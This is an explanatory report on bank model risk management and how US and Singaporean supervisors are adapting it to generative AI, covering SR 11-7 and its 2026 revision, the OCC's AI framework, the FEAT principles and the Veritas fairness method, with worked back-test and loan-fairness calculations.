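# How Asian and Gulf financial supervisors are adapting model risk rules to generative AI

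## What is model risk management, and what does it assume about a model?

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. A model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm when people act on a wrong estimate, or use a sound one for the wrong purpose. Model risk management is the set of routines banks use to limit that risk. Banks keep a register of their models, have people who didn't build a model check it, monitor its performance, and restrict or retire it when it performs badly. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, expect banks to have these routines and examine them.

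The best-known statement of model risk management is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is shorter and excludes generative AI, so the 2011 document still describes the practice more fully.

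### What counts as a model, and how one causes loss

Under the 2011 definition, a model is a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It has three components. In a credit scorecard, the input component is the applicant's form and repayment record. The processing component awards points for each item and adds them up. The reporting component converts the total into a predicted chance of default and presents it to a loan officer. A method that uses opinions as inputs still counts as a model if its output is a number. Methods with qualitative outputs fell outside the definition, although under a footnote banks were still supposed to control them rigorously.

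Such a model can lose a bank money in two ways. It may be wrong because its developers chose poor data, left out something important or made a coding mistake. Or it may be sound but misapplied. A scorecard built on salaried borrowers, for example, may predict poorly for the self-employed. A bank can misuse a model unintentionally by continuing to use it after customers or markets have moved outside the conditions its developers had in mind. The Federal Reserve and OCC also ask banks to assess their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumption and fail at once.

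### Who builds, checks and audits it

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, describes them in the *Corporate governance* (2026) chapter of its guidelines. The business line takes risks and is responsible for them. The risk management and compliance functions, which are independent of the business, measure and monitor those risks. Internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangement works.

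The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners that the agency withdrew in April 2026, applied the scheme to models. The lending department, as the owner of a scorecard, is responsible for its performance and must tell the validators about any change. The validators are independent risk staff who check that the model is sound and works for its intended use. Auditors do not repeat the validation, but check that it was done on time, that the register of models is complete, and that the validators had the skill and standing to object.

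The Federal Reserve and OCC call the principle behind this "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence, and influence is the easiest of the three to show on paper without having it in practice. The two agencies suggest looking for evidence that the bank has changed models because of validation. They are also sceptical of relying on a model's users to criticise it, because users tend to dispute results that hurt them but not those that favour them. The OCC's examiners also worried that developers and validators, who have similar training, consult each other informally, which can weaken the independence that reporting lines are meant to protect.

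### The three parts of validation

Validation begins with *conceptual soundness*. Validators read the documentation and ask why the developers chose these variables, this data and this method over the alternatives. They also run their own tests, such as sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input slightly and see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount. A large jump suggests an unstable model. For a scorecard, they would check whether the people in the development data resemble the people now applying.

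*Ongoing monitoring* starts when the model goes into business use. Staff check that the data feeds stay accurate, that nobody alters the code without approval and that a log records every change. They also compare the model's results with an alternative, such as a credit bureau's score. This is called benchmarking. Finally, they count overrides, cases where a loan officer goes against the scorecard. If officers override it often, or regularly get better results that way, the scorecard probably needs rebuilding.

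*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened. In back-testing, its strictest form, the bank compares forecasts with real outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks should review every model at least once a year and validate material changes before using them. If validators find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or allow it only under tight limits.

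### A back-test with real numbers

The Singapore bank DBS publishes a back-test every year. One table covers revolving retail credit, such as credit cards, and sorts about 1.84 million borrowers into six bands by the default rate that the bank's models predicted for them. A scorecard works the same way, with each range of scores corresponding to a predicted rate. The predictions below are as of the end of 2024, and the defaults are from 2025. The default counts exclude customers who were not yet borrowing when the year began. The observed rate is defaults divided by borrowers.

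| Band (predicted default rate) | Average prediction | Borrowers at end of 2024 | Defaults in 2025 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15% | 0.11% | 648,726 | 955 | 0.15% |
| 0.15 to 0.25% | 0.19% | 442,709 | 591 | 0.13% |
| 0.25 to 0.50% | 0.36% | 230,619 | 845 | 0.37% |
| 0.50 to 2.50% | 1.60% | 398,423 | 3,431 | 0.86% |
| 2.50 to 10% | 5.05% | 78,349 | 3,915 | 5.00% |
| 10 to 100% | 22.24% | 37,101 | 6,562 | 17.69% |

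A validator would use this table to check whether riskier bands default more often and whether the predicted default rates are accurate. The ranking holds up well, except that the two safest bands came out in the wrong order, by a margin that chance could just about explain. The predicted rates are less consistent. They are almost exact in two bands, but in the band from 0.50% to 2.50%, the models implied about 6,400 defaults and the bank saw 3,431. Defaults in that band were also roughly half the predicted number in 2024, so the gap is not limited to one year.

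A model that predicts too many defaults errs on the safe side when a bank uses it to set capital, but it would lead the bank to overcharge good customers if used to price loans. The Federal Reserve and OCC warn banks against letting such caution become a reason not to improve a model.

In the safest band, the models implied about 710 defaults but 955 occurred, far more than chance would explain if borrowers defaulted independently of one another. A year earlier, the band's default rate was on target at 0.10%. One bad year is not enough to reject a model whose predictions are based on many years of defaults, and DBS judges its models by the long-run average, which for this band is 0.12% and within the range. A good validator would still ask what changed in 2025.

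A model can rank borrowers well and still forecast their default rates poorly. In the card table of DBS Bank (Hong Kong)'s *Regulatory Disclosures*, the 2025 default rates rise from each band to the next, which makes the model excellent for sorting applicants. But its forecasts were poor, because every actual rate was only between a third and three quarters of the predicted one.

### What the scorecard takes for granted

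All of this works because of four conditions that hardly need stating when the model is a scorecard.

One assumption is that the model is *stable*. Last year's back-test is useful evidence about next year only if the bank keeps using the same model or knows exactly what it changed. DBS introduced a new model for Singapore home loans in the second half of 2025. For the end of 2024, its older back-test has 21,130 home-loan borrowers in the safest band, and its newer one has 101,117. The total number of borrowers is almost identical in both, so the bank evidently ran its old customers through the new model and restated the table. It could do that because it had both the model and the records.

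Validators also need a *defined use*. Under the 2011 guidance, model development starts with a clear statement of purpose, and validators judge the model against it. For example, the purpose of a card-default model is to predict whether one kind of customer will default.

Model risk management also assumes that there is a *measurable right answer*. DBS's Hong Kong bank counts a borrower as in default when a payment is more than 90 days late, or when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without action such as seizing security. The second test takes judgement, but the bank still has a number at the end of the year to compare with the model's forecast. This assumption does not always hold for conventional models. DBS's 2025 back-test for governments and similar borrowers covers 62 of them, none of which defaulted, so a validator can learn almost nothing from it. In such cases the Federal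 Reserve and OCC want banks to pay closer attention to the model's limits and make sure senior managers know about them.

Finally, validators need *access to how the model was built*, since they judge conceptual soundness largely by reading the developers' evidence. The 2011 text also covers models from outside suppliers. Under it, banks should get the vendor to explain the design, share test results and state the limitations. If the code stays secret, they should rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and track results on their own customers. They should also plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. This fallback is sensible, but outside testing relies on the other three conditions, which are that the model stays the same, does a known job and gives answers that someone can check.

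### A customer-service assistant

A hypothetical retail bank puts an assistant in its mobile app to answer customers' questions about fees and complaints. As is common, the assistant draws on the bank's own price list, account terms and complaints procedure, and uses a general-purpose model that a vendor hosts. A customer asks, "Why did you charge me for using my card in Tokyo?"

The core of the assistant is a *large language model*, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer tuned those numbers on an enormous body of text until the program could predict well which fragment of text comes next. The program writes an answer by predicting one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, so the same question can produce different answers. Nobody trained it specifically for bank fees. The same model can translate a letter or write software, which is why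 people call it general-purpose.

This strains the assumption that a model has a defined use. The bank has to define the use itself, and customers will go beyond it: the person asking about Tokyo may go on to ask whether to take out a loan. The assumption of a measurable right answer is also hard to meet. Many wordings are correct, a reply can state the fee accurately and still mislead the customer about who pays it, and no event a year later shows whether the reply was right. It is doubtful that the assistant would have counted as a model under the 2011 definition, because its output is prose. In 2021 the OCC listed chatbots among banks' uses of AI but said only that some AI may qualify as a model. It advised banks to match their controls to the risk, whether or not a tool is classed as a model.

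A *prompt* is the text that the model receives each time. It combines the customer's question with the bank's standing instructions, for example to answer only from the documents supplied and to pass any report of fraud to a person. These instructions help determine the output, as variables and weights do in a scorecard, but they are plain sentences that an employee can rewrite in five minutes, and a small rewording may alter answers on subjects the employee never considered. This makes stability harder to maintain. Sensitivity analysis is also harder, because a customer's question has no sensible range to test, unlike income on a loan form.

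With *retrieval*, software searches the bank's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. For the Tokyo question, it should find the current foreign-transaction fee. If last year's price list is still in the library, it may find that too, and the assistant may confidently give the customer an old figure. Retrieval partly restores a measurable right answer, because a checker can compare the reply with the passage it was based on. But it also means the assistant's answers can change whenever someone uploads a document, even if the model stays the same.

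*Vendor hosting* means that the model runs on the supplier's computers, and the bank's software sends it prompts and receives text over a network. The bank cannot see the model's parameters or training data, and it learns about the vendor's testing only what the vendor chooses to disclose. This is the clearest strain on the assumption that the bank has access to the model. It also puts further strain on the assumption of stability, because the vendor can update or retire the model. DBS could run past customers through its new home-loan model and compare it with the old one, but a bank cannot rerun last year's prompts on a version its vendor has switched off.

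The three lines of defence fit the assistant only loosely. The customer-service department owns it, independent risk staff validate it and auditors check their work, much as they would for a scorecard. But another company built the core model, and the bank's validators can ask that company only what the contract allows. Beyond that, the validators have to judge the assistant from samples of its answers.

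## What do US bank supervisors now expect, and why did they leave generative AI out?

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a twelve-page text for conventional models. The agencies mention generative AI only in one footnote, where they put it out of scope, so a bank running the fee assistant described above will find almost nothing in the text about it. The rest of the text still matters for generative AI because the OCC used some of the same principles in its November 2026 advice to examiners on these systems.

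### A narrower definition and more weight on materiality

The three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on applying it to systems that detect money laundering. The OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The agencies did not seek public comment first, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

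A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance and turns data into numerical estimates. The agencies added the word "complex" and dropped mathematical theories from the list. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A credit scorecard should still count as a model, since statisticians derive its points from repayment data, but a program that flags every cash deposit above a set amount should not. Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies were trying to bring fewer systems under the guidance and reassure banks that were unsure about their simpler tools.

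Supervisors expect banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much depends on the model's output, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio a scorecard is used for. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks ranks above one that does neither. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor its performance and check whether it becomes more important. The 2011 guidance mentioned materiality but gave banks no method for assessing it.

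The agencies kept the three parts of validation and the principle of effective challenge but cut most of the detail about how to carry them out.

| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, such as tying pay to the quality of reviews | "Sufficient independence" to stay objective |
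| Board's role | Approve model policies and review them every year | Clear roles and accountability, with no specific duties for the board |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understand the model, monitor it and compare it with outcomes; no mention of a contingency plan |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1 billion in assets at the FDIC | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |

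Sullivan & Cromwell traces the $30 billion threshold to the OCC, which treats banks below that size as community banks. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies on many complex models or has moved beyond ordinary community banking.

Some of the more flexible wording in the 2026 text would have suited generative AI, but the agencies excluded the technology. The text says that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and that validators may learn more by benchmarking the model or using interpretability measures, which estimate what drives its output. It accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data and method secret, but says the principles still apply. It also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, under tighter limits or closer monitoring.

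### How the footnote works

The Federal Reserve and its two partner agencies left out generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI systems take actions, such as moving money, as well as producing text. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. Other kinds of AI stay in scope, so a machine-learning model that predicts card defaults needs validation under the guidance, while a generative AI assistant that explains card fees does not.

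The footnote does not define either excluded category, so it is unclear how the guidance applies to systems that combine excluded and included models. For example, a bank might use a language model to read a small firm's accounts and pass the figures to a scorecard. The scorecard is in scope and, on a plain reading of the footnote, the language model is not. But validators are supposed to check the quality of a scorecard's inputs, so they would have to examine the language model's output anyway.

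Because of the exclusion, a bank can now point to the footnote if an examiner tries to hold a chatbot to the model guidance. The fee assistant probably fell outside the 2011 definition too. But in a speech that April, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). On her account, what examiners asked for in practice had mattered more than the definition.

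### What force the guidance has

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism usually means a written finding, such as the OCC's "matters requiring attention", that the bank must fix something. A bank that ignores such a finding can face an enforcement order.

A footnote considerably narrows the sentence, which on its own seems to make the guidance optional. Supervisors may still act over violations of law, or over "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more carefully that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank simply for skipping an annual review, but can do so if a neglected model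 has led the bank to misprice a large loan book, since that is unsound banking regardless of the guidance on reviews.

The 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, as Sullivan & Cromwell points out. But it repeatedly referred to "supervisory expectations", which banks had reason to treat as requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

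The promise about criticism has no effect on generative AI, because the guidance sets no expectations for it. Banks' use of generative AI is still subject to the general standard of safety and soundness and to ordinary law. That standard has become harder for examiners to use. Following a joint final rule, the OCC has revised its rules on when examiners may issue and escalate findings, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, called on the agencies to scrap such policies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that a higher bar for criticism could obstruct the oversight that AI risks require.

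An AI assistant that misquotes a fee to a few hundred customers will not threaten a large bank's solvency, so an examiner would have stronger grounds to object under consumer law than under safety and soundness standards.

### The case for leaving it out

Bowman argues that supervisors had been applying guidance from 2011 to technology its drafters never had in mind, and that new technology may need a different approach. She also argues that guidance should not stop banks, particularly small ones, from adopting useful tools. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had made a similar complaint in a letter to the White House science office, covered in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The letter blamed outdated frameworks for delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity. The institute's members would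 benefit from lighter rules, but the complaint is plausible, because having to document the theory behind a language model could long delay a bank that wants to use it to sort suspicious emails.

The other explanation is that the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework. Chris Stanley, in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, thinks the agencies held back for this reason and that banks must govern generative AI all the same. Stanley also sees a change of attitude between the 2011 guidance, which guarded against bad models, and the 2026 version, which takes into account the risk of not using models at all.

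### The case against

Few critics want SR 11-7 restored for chatbots. The opinion article that cites the Government Accountability Office accepts that applying the old rules rigidly to language models slowed sensible projects, but it objects to removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests these systems and who challenges them, and the bank now has to guess which answers will satisfy them.

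The article is most persuasive on AI agents. SR 11-7 dealt with models that each had their own owner and validator. Agents often work in chains, where one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread before any single owner notices. The article cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The survey covered companies in general, and banks have more practice than most at controlling risk, so the figures suggest a gap but don't show how large it is in banking.

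According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general share the concern and want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that excluded AI agents from their guidance in 2026.

The agencies left generative AI "out of scope" because it is "rapidly evolving", which is weak reasoning. Fast change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules and to revise whatever supervisors write, but it does not show that they should write nothing. By November the OCC had started from the same premise and written something.

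### The request for information

The agencies treated the exclusion as provisional. On the day the guidance came out, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". US agencies use these requests to formally consult the public before deciding on policy. This one was to cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The OCC repeated the plan in a risk report that spring and added that the replies might inform future expectations, according to Orrick (2026). On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

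As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request for information they announced nearly eight months earlier, so there are no questions or replies to analyse. It is sometimes confused with the *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the CFPB, a consumer protection agency, issued with four other agencies in 2021, before banks had much generative AI to describe.

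The only consultation to go ahead in the meantime was run by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. It published a draft report on sound practices for AI in June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. Bowman chairs the committee responsible, and an official from Singapore led the drafting. *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026) stresses materiality and a lighter touch for low-risk uses, much as the US guidance does. But the draft covers AI in general, so the United States has helped to write international advice on a subject that its own model guidance omits.

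### What examiners ask in practice

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for a policy. By June 2026 they were doing so in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) says the questions covered governance, vendor risk and "kill switches", the means of shutting a system down quickly. By October the questions were more pointed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. That report relies on unnamed sources, but the OCC's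 own publications are consistent with it.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, announced in its notice *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The new term covers the same technologies, including modest ones like the fee assistant. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest (OCC, 2026). The OCC calls these systems novel and fast-changing, almost the words of the April footnote, but this time it concludes that the framework should change regularly.

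The OCC ranks risk by the consequences of failure, the power a bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, with little weight on technical sophistication. A crude rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. By these criteria, the fee assistant would rank as less risky than an agent that could also refund the fee, even if the same language model powered both.

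The framework has sixteen components, and a client note, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), goes through them. A few would give the fee assistant's validators something to work with:

- Before launch and after any material change, the bank may write down what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. For the assistant, that could mean fees and complaints only, with no advice on loans.
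- Some model risk principles "may be instructive" for validation and monitoring. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to a system that gives varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating.
- Monitoring may cover rare, harmful errors as well as average performance, which matters for an assistant that is right about fees 99 times in 100 and badly wrong the other time.

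Nearly every item in the OCC's framework is qualified with "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no expectations for banks, although it does reveal what OCC examiners are likely to consider. This partly answers the critics, because banks now have a published list of topics to prepare for, and the list again includes validation, though in a looser form. Banks still have no standard for judging whether their work is good enough. Because only the OCC issued the framework, a bank that answers to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can treat it only as a hint.

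Banks with state charters may hear more from their state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September 2026. That month, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners do not need new rules for AI and already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

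### Which other rules reach the fee assistant

Because the assistant runs on a supplier's model, the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships applies. It covers choosing a supplier, the contract, monitoring and exit, and holds the bank responsible for the service throughout. This restores some of what the agencies cut from the model guidance, since an exit plan has much in common with a contingency plan. But it is also only guidance, and it may change. Bowman called it vague in April and said the Federal Reserve was working to update and simplify it.

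Consumer law binds the bank more firmly. The OCC's framework states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, several of which apply to the customer who asked about the charge in Tokyo. Federal law prohibits deceptive practices, and a misleading statement about a fee can be deceptive even if nobody at the bank intended it. If the assistant quotes a fee from last year's price list, the bank cannot excuse the error by blaming the retrieval software.

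The customer's question may also have legal effects. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a request for clarification about a debit card transaction can count as a notice of error. The bank then normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 90 days for a card payment made abroad, like the one in Tokyo, if it provisionally credits the customer's account. An assistant that accurately explains foreign fees but doesn't alert anyone at the bank could put the bank in breach, and a validator who scored only the accuracy of replies would miss this.

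The bank faces more risk if the same customer then asks about a loan, because fair-lending law bars discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction and can cover what the assistant tells people about applying. Bowman acknowledged in July that AI closer to individual credit decisions raises legal compliance challenges, as PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion* reports. She advised using existing risk management frameworks and adding controls suited to each application, which leaves the bank to work out what those controls should be.

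## What did Singapore's FEAT principles and Veritas project ask firms to measure?

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, began considering AI controls in 2018, when the AI in banks was mostly scorecards and other predictive models. MAS first issued a set of principles, then brought banks and insurers together in a project called Veritas to turn them into tests. The work went furthest on fairness, where validators can check results with arithmetic.

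### The fourteen principles

MAS issued its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, on 12 November 2018. They cover "artificial intelligence and data analytics", so an ordinary statistical scorecard falls under them along with machine learning. Industry helped to write them. David Hardoon, then MAS's chief data officer, co-chaired the drafting committee, which according to the trade news site Finextra included people from the banks DBS and OCBC, the insurer Allianz and the telecoms company SingTel. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international financial inclusion programme, reprints the full text. In shortened form, the principles are:

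| Heading | No. | What a firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | Avoid systematically disadvantaging individuals or groups, unless it can justify the decisions |
| | 2 | Justify any use of personal attributes as inputs |
| | 3 | Regularly validate data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to minimise unintentional bias |
| | 4 | Regularly review decisions to check that models behave as intended |
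| Ethics | 5 | Keep its use of AI in line with its own values and codes of conduct |
| | 6 | Hold AI-driven decisions to at least the ethical standards it applies to human ones |
| Accountability | 7 | Have an appropriate internal authority approve the use |
| | 8 | Answer for models it bought as well as models it built |
| | 9 | Keep management and the board aware of its use of AI |
| | 10 | Let people enquire about decisions that affect them, appeal and ask for a review |
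| | 11 | Take account of verified, relevant information those people supply |
| Transparency | 12 | Tell the public that it uses AI |
| | 13 | Explain on request what data it used about a person and how the data affected the decision |
| | 14 | Explain on request what the decision may mean for that person |

The principles have less force than supervisory guidelines. Firms were to consider them when designing their own controls and to match their effort to the materiality of the decision. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) described them as a rough, non-prescriptive blueprint for rules that might be a few years away. Principles 1 and 2 both depend on whether a firm can justify what it does, but MAS set no criteria for that. PwC also found very little guidance on appeals, such as how detailed a review should be or when a customer's appeal should succeed.

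### How Veritas grew

MAS announced Veritas in November 2019 to help firms check their systems against the principles. The first phase, in 2020, covered only fairness in two uses of AI. The Singapore bank UOB and the software company Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, an innovation arm of the insurer IAG and the non-profit Gradient Institute worked on customer marketing, meaning models that choose whom to offer a product. The consortium, which had grown to 25 members, published the results in January 2021 as two papers and open-source code, according to MAS's *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

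The second phase extended the work to the other principles and to insurance. In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 firms, published five more papers. Swiss Re and Accenture revised the fairness method and tried it on life insurance underwriting. UOB, AXA and Accenture wrote a method for ethics and accountability and applied it to marketing and to detecting fraudulent insurance claims. Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera covered transparency. MAS said the ethics method added quantified measures to firms' existing qualitative checks, and the transparency method was a way to decide how much explanation a model needs and for whom.

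An explanation of a predictive model's decision can be quite concrete. *Responsible AI trade-offs in Insurance*, a talk by a Swiss Re data scientist (Baldassarre, 2023), gives the example of an applicant who is refused insurance and learns that asking for $1,000 less cover would have changed the result. Such advice helps only if the person can act on it, which rules out changes such as being five years older. It can also help people game the system or reveal how the model works.

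The consortium released its first software toolkit with the 2022 papers. Version 2.0 followed in June 2023, when the consortium had grown to 31 members (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*, 2023).

### The fairness assessment, step by step

The fairness method has five parts, which Li Xuchun of MAS labels A to E in slides (Li 2021, in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*). For the scorecard, they would be roughly as follows.

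- **Part A: objectives and context.** The lending department writes down what the scorecard is for, whom it affects and what harm it could do. One harm is refusing someone who would have repaid. Another is lending to someone who then can't keep up. The department also states its fairness objective, for example that men and women who can repay should have the same chance of a loan.
- **Part B: bias in data and models.** Staff look for distortions that nobody intended. Baldassarre's example is a set of car-loan records with too few women in it, which a developer can correct by giving the women's records more weight.
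- **Part C: disadvantage.** The department picks a measure that fits its objective, calculates it for each group and compares the results with a limit set in advance.
- **Part D: personal attributes.** If the scorecard uses age or marital status, the department has to show why. Staff can remove the attribute, run the model again and see how much accuracy and fairness change.
- **Part E: monitoring.** Staff check that the bank will notice if the gap between groups widens after launch.

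In the first version, the people who build and run the system answer 18 questions across these parts, and an independent assessor judges the answers. The second version has 13 questions on fairness and four general ones, spread over the stages of a model's development so that staff answer many of them before the model exists. It also puts the questions on personal attributes before the measurement of disadvantage.

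A Veritas assessor resembles a validator, except that the assessor compares the system with a fairness objective written by the system's owner. A validator compares a scorecard's forecasts with defaults, which the lending department does not choose. Lachlan McCalman of the Gradient Institute, who worked on the first phase, defends the Veritas approach in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021). He argues that people reasonably disagree about what is fair, and that a method meant for a whole industry can't settle the question for each system. The designers therefore asked owners to "stake a claim" and then prove that they meet it. Experts can judge the proof, while customers, ethics panels and regulators can dispute the claim.

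That argument holds only if outsiders see the claim. McCalman hoped that firms would publish at least part of their assessments, but the scheme was voluntary and the contents are commercially sensitive. If nobody outside the bank reads the objective, the owner can pick an easy one, and the method gives the assessor no basis for objecting. The choice of objective matters a great deal, as a small calculation shows.

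### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for the same loan. The bank's scorecard puts them into three bands, and the repayment rate within each band is the same for both groups. In the strong band, 95% would repay.

| Score band | Share who would repay | Group 1 applicants | Group 2 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 600 | 300 |
| Fair | 90% | 200 | 300 |
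| Weak | 50% | 200 | 400 |

The bank lends to strong and fair scorers and refuses weak ones. Its *approval rate*, the share of applicants it approves, is 80% for Group 1 and 60% for Group 2.

Among applicants who would repay, the *true-positive rate* is the share the bank approves. In Group 1, 850 people would repay (570 strong scorers, 180 fair and 100 weak), and the bank approves 750 of them, or 88%. In Group 2, 755 would repay and the bank approves 555 of them, or 74%.

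Firms often use the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring, to decide whether a gap is too large. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. The scorecard fails on approval rates, because Group 2's rate is 75% of Group 1's, but passes on true-positive rates, where the figure is 83%.

A third measure, the *false-negative rate*, reverses the second result. It is the share of people who would repay but whom the bank refuses, or 100% minus the true-positive rate, so it contains the same information. The rate is 12% for Group 1 and 26% for Group 2, more than twice as high, and a bank that allowed a relative difference of only 20% would fail by a wide margin. An owner who wanted a good result could report the share of creditworthy people approved instead of the share refused.

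The approval rate and the true-positive rate give different results because the first covers all applicants and the second covers only those who would repay. With a perfect scorecard, every applicant who would repay would get a loan, so the true-positive rate would be 100% in both groups. Approval rates would still differ, at 85% and 76%, because more people in Group 1 would repay. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a staff paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, explains that when risk differs between groups, no lender can satisfy all three families of fairness measure (equal outcomes, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions) at once. The invented scorecard's decisions are equally reliable, since a score means the same thing in both groups, and this is why it fails to equalise outcomes and error rates.

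Closing the gap in approval rates costs the bank money. Suppose each repaid loan earns the bank S$1,000 and each default loses it S$5,000. The bank can close the gap by lending to 200 of Group 2's weak scorers, chosen at random, or by refusing all of Group 1's fair scorers.

| Policy | Approval rate (Group 1 / Group 2) | True-positive rate (Group 1 / Group 2) | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
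| Same pass mark for everyone | 80% / 60% | 88% / 74% | 80% | S$830,000 |
| Also lend to 200 weak scorers in Group 2 | 80% / 80% | 88% / 87% | 80% | S$430,000 |
| Refuse the 200 fair scorers in Group 1 | 60% / 60% | 67% / 74% | 72% | S$750,000 |

Lending to the weak scorers nearly closes both gaps but cuts profit by almost half. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, doesn't change because half the extra borrowers repay and half default. It treats refusing a good customer and lending to a bad one as equal mistakes, though they aren't equal for the bank, so a validator who used accuracy to measure the cost of fairness would find none. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared ways of correcting bias on seven real credit datasets and included profit, which earlier research had left out.

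Refusing Group 1's fair scorers costs only S$80,000, but nobody in Group 2 gets an extra loan, and 180 people in Group 1 who would have repaid lose theirs. Creditworthy people in Group 1 now do worse than those in Group 2. A bank that only wanted to meet the four-fifths threshold could refuse 50 fair scorers in Group 1, at a cost of S$20,000. The true-positive rate is the better guide here because it shows when a bank does this. It is also closer to measuring what most people would object to, which is refusing applicants whose own finances don't justify it.

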